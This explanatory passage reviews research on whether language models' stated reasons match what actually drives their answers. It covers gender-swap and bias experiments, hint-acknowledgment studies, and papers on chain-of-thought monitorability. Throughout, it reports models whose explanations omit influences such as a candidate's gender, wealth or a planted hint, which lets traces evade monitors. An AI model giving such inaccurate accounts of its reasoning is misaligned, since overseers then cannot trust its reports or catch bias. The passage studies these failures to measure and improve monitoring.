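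A shift of 44 points is far too large to be due to chance with 100 runs per condition. But if the researchers had run each version only once, the same candidate would have won both times in about 40% of attempts, and they would have seen no sign of bias. The researchers also discarded the model's refusals and replaced them with further runs, so the figures don't show whether gender affected how often the model refused to choose.

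The explanations cited the candidates' traits and skills in 85% of runs before the swap and 83% after it, and their ages in 62% and 72%. In one explanation from before the swap, candidate B's youth counted in her favour because it gave her energy and stamina. In one from after the swap, candidate A's age counted in her favour because it gave her experience. Two explanations can't show how common this pattern is, but if it is common, age fails the mark of direction, since it favoured the woman whether she was the younger or the older candidate.

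### Comparing effects with explanations

Matton and colleagues define two quantities for every *concept* in a question, such as the candidates' genders. The *causal concept effect* is the average distance that the output distribution moves when the concept changes:

$$CE(x, C) = \frac{1}{|C'|} \sum_{c' \in C'} D\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

Here *x* is the original question, *C′* is the set of other values the concept could take, *x<sub>c→c′</sub>* is the question with the new value, *Y* is the answer and *D* is the KL divergence. If the gender swap were the only change considered, the effect of gender in the nurse question would be about 0.42.

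The *explanation-implied effect* of a concept is the probability that the model's explanation presents it as having influenced the answer. For gender in the nurse question, this is zero. The *faithfulness* score for a question is the correlation, across its concepts, between their actual effects and their explanation-implied effects. The score is close to 1 if the explanations most often cite the concepts with the largest effects, and negative if they tend to cite those with smaller effects.

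GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question and rewrote the question with one concept removed or replaced. The researchers then ran the model under test 50 times on each version. Fifty runs per version is a small sample for estimating the KL divergence between the two sets of answers. The divergence can't be negative, so noise pushes the estimate up on average. With three possible answers and no real effect, the estimate from two batches of 50 runs is typically about 0.04. It becomes infinite if an answer appears after the change but never appeared in the original 50 runs.

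Matton and colleagues reduce this problem by analysing all the questions together in a Bayesian hierarchical model, which works as follows:

- Each edit has its own effect on the log-odds of each answer.
- Edits in the same category, such as identity, share a prior, which is a bell curve centred on zero. The data determine its width.
- If most identity edits do little, the curve is narrow, and the model treats one large apparent effect as mostly noise and shrinks it. If identity edits often do a lot, the curve is wide and large effects survive.

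Because the curve is centred on zero, gender can help a candidate in one question and hurt her in another. The shrinkage also counteracts the exaggeration caused by selecting large effects. But it requires assuming that concepts in a category have effects of similar size, and the categories are broad. For the social bias questions, the researchers merged 40 categories into three: context, behaviour and identity.

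They tested 30 questions designed to provoke social bias and 30 questions from medical licensing exams. They later added the small open model Llama 3.1 8B on the first set. The scores are averages over questions, with 90% credible intervals in brackets:

| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
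| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 (0.49 to 1.00) | not tested |

The less capable models scored higher, but the intervals overlap so much that this is weak evidence about which model explains itself best.

The individual questions are more informative. In one, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven, and the models are asked which man is generally incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that they couldn't tell, and the two GPT models attributed this to the story's ambiguity. But when the researchers removed any mention of the men's wealth, both GPT models often picked the man who asked for help. For GPT-4o, the men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 but appeared in none of its explanations, while the men's actions had an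 effect of 0.03 and appeared in all of them. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training leads the models to avoid judging people when their social identity is mentioned, which might be a good reason not to answer but isn't the reason the models gave.

A model can also score high while omitting a consideration that affected its answers. On a question about which of two office workers is productive, GPT-3.5 scored 0.84, although it never mentioned that one of them used a wheelchair, a fact that had an effect of 0.13. The score also doesn't reflect the direction of an effect, because the KL divergence has no sign. An explanation that cites someone's age as a point in her favour counts as faithful even if her age counted against her.

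As with the team and the budget, the method underestimates the effect of concepts that other parts of the question imply. Removing the eating disorder from a medical question about a patient with anorexia had hardly any effect on any model. Matton and colleagues suggest that this is because the rest of the case was closely related to the disorder.

### Hints and how researchers decide that a model used them

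Another kind of experiment adds a consideration that is easy to recognise in an explanation, usually a hint that names one answer to a question. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the best-known example, in which Chen and colleagues (2025) put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old. Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found acknowledgment rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. His figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, compared with 39% in the earlier experiment. He suggests the figures differ because his hints were more explicit and his judge defined acknowledgment more broadly, and that the model may also have changed.

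These rates depend on how one decides that a hint influenced an answer. Young ran each model once on each question without a hint and once with each hint, at temperature 0. He counted a hint as influential if the answer changed to match it. Like any test that uses greedy decoding, this rule misses a hint that raises the probability of an answer from 5% to 45%, and it counts changes caused only by numerical variation on the server.

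Young's data suggest a rough upper limit on the number of false changes. One of his hints only moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, and 186 of its 5,976 runs met the rule for influence. Suppose that random changes are equally common under every hint, and that moving an answer to the top doesn't make models less likely to choose it. Then at most about 186 of the apparent influences for each hint are false. The hint that gave an answer supposedly taken from a stolen key had 3,232 apparent influences, so at most about 6% of them are false. The hint that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation had only 650, so up to 29% could be false. If none of those false cases acknowledged the hint, the true acknowledgment rate could be as high as 50%, compared with the reported 35.5%. Noise therefore distorts the figures most for weak hints, where it makes models appear to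 acknowledge hints less often than they do.

The choice of hint also matters. Like Young, *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares two greedy answers, but its hints point to the correct answer so that a monitor can't detect their influence from the answer alone. The disadvantage is that the model may well reach the correct answer without help. *CRoS* (2026) instead uses wrong hints, questions that the model had answered correctly without them, and an open-ended format in which a random guess is unlikely to match the hint.

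The lower bound on the probability of necessity, (*p* − *q*)/*p*, shows how much this matters. If a correct hint raises the probability of the hinted answer from 50% to 80%, the hint made the difference in at least 37.5% of the runs that give that answer. If a wrong hint to an open-ended question raises it from 0.5% to 30%, the bound is about 98%, so one run that gives the hinted answer is nearly enough to show that the model used the hint. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of commercial models on medical questions, reports "hint adherence", which doesn't separate such cases because it counts every hinted run that gives the suggested answer, including those that would have given it without the hint.

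Several papers from October 2026 estimate the share of hinted answers that the hint caused, instead of classifying single answers. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a lower bound, the smallest share that the hint can have caused. It divides the rate at which traces attribute the answer to the hint by this share and caps the result at 1. For example, if a hint raises the probability of an answer from 20% to 50%, it caused at least 60% of the hinted answers. If 45% of the hinted answers come with an acknowledgment, the score is 0.75. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) computes one score from the lower bound and another from an upper bound, because the true share may be larger than the lower bound. In this example the hint could have caused all the hinted answers, which would lower the score to 0.45.

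Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, applied the same measure to facts that belong in the question. They gave models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families difficult medical cases, removed one fact about the patient at a time, and compared how often the model reached the right diagnosis with and without it. They scored only cases with an estimated shift of more than 8 points, partly to avoid mistaking sampling noise for an effect. To rule out traces that merely rationalised an answer the model already had, they looked separately at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of the right diagnosis without a trace. In these cases the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never acknowledged either influence. This agrees with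 Macar and colleagues' finding that a hint can change the answer through a trace that never mentions it.

### Stated reasons have a distribution too

A model samples its explanation just as it samples its answer, so the reasons it gives vary from run to run. For the nurse question, GPT-3.5 cited the candidates' ages in 62 of 100 runs. Asking a model once why it said yes therefore gives one sample from a distribution of stated reasons.

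Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured this variation with hints. They ran three small models 128 times on each question, kept the runs that gave the hinted answer, and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* traces mentions the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the probability at *k* = 16 was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the other two models. When the hint was in metadata or marked by black squares, sampling more traces made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many traces that omit the hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any explanation must leave something out.

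Crediting a model with mentioning the hint if any of its sampled traces does so may be fair to the model, but it doesn't help someone who reads only one trace. If each trace independently mentions the hint with probability *v*, at least one of *k* traces does so with probability 1 − (1 − *v*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With 16 traces, this reaches 90% when *v* is only about 13%, so someone who reads one trace would find no mention of the hint about 87% of the time.

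The distribution of stated reasons also depends on whether one reads the reasoning trace or only the final answer. Young counted keywords and found that about 87.5% of the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Checking an explanation against what the model does next

An explanation should help us predict what the model would do in similar cases. If a model outputs "yes, because she has led a team", we might predict a no for the same application with the team leadership removed. But if the model outputs no for the shortened application only 60% of the time, a single run will seem to refute the explanation four times in ten, even if the explanation is true.

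If a model gives answer A 60% of the time, no prediction of its answer can be right more often than that. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) allow for this limit in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They score explanations by how much they help another model predict the first model's answers to related questions, and they sample ten answers to each question to estimate how many errors no explanation could have prevented.

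They used this to study models trained to reason in fewer tokens. The explanations usually became less useful for prediction, mainly because the answers had become less consistent. One example is Olmo3-7B-Think, which was used to judge from medical records whether patients had diabetes. Before the extra training, it answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and its traces gave glucose as the deciding factor. After one version of the training, it answered yes in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its traces still gave prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, although its answers now depended less on glucose.

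One can also ask a model what would have changed its answer. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked seven models, now old, to edit a question so that their answer would change, and then had them answer the edited question. Llama 3.1 70B correctly solved a problem about the weight of a parcel (16 pounds) and was then asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26. On school mathematics, most of the models produced the intended answer less than 10% of the time. The models ran at temperature 0, so random sampling explains little of the failure.

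### Agreement on average

Suppose we run the interview model 1,000 times on an application that mentions the team, and it invites the applicant 600 times. Its explanations cite the team in 200 of those 600 runs. Without the mention of the team, it would invite her about 400 times, so the lower bound is one third, the same as the share of explanations that cite the team. The score used in the hint experiments would be a perfect 1.

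Two very different models could produce these figures. To tell them apart, we have to hold the random numbers fixed, so that there is a fact about which invitations depended on the team:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations that depended on the team | 200 | 200 |
| How many of these explanations cite the team | 200 | 0 |
| Invitations that would have come anyway | 400 | 400 |
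| How many of these explanations cite the team | 0 | 200 |

The first model's explanations are always right, but the second model's are wrong in 400 of 600 runs, because they omit the team whenever it made the difference and cite it only when it didn't. A third model might cite the team in a random third of its explanations, regardless of what produced the answer, and it would also score 1. Comparing conditions can't show whether the attribute influenced any particular response, so Bürger and colleagues make claims only about distributions of reasoning traces.

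We can learn more from a mismatch between the distributions than from a match. In the nurse experiment, candidate B won 74% of runs as a woman and 30% as a man, so on any account that holds the random numbers fixed, at least 59% of her wins as a woman depended on her gender. None of the explanations cited gender, so although we don't know which wins depended on it, the explanations for all of those wins left it out.

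To check the explanation of a single run, a company would have to replay the run with the recorded random numbers. With three or more possible answers, the result could still depend on the order in which the company's software lists them. If the draw was truly random and Lewis is right, the explanation could be true only in a weaker sense, such as that the team raised the probability of yes or that the model relied on the team in its trace.
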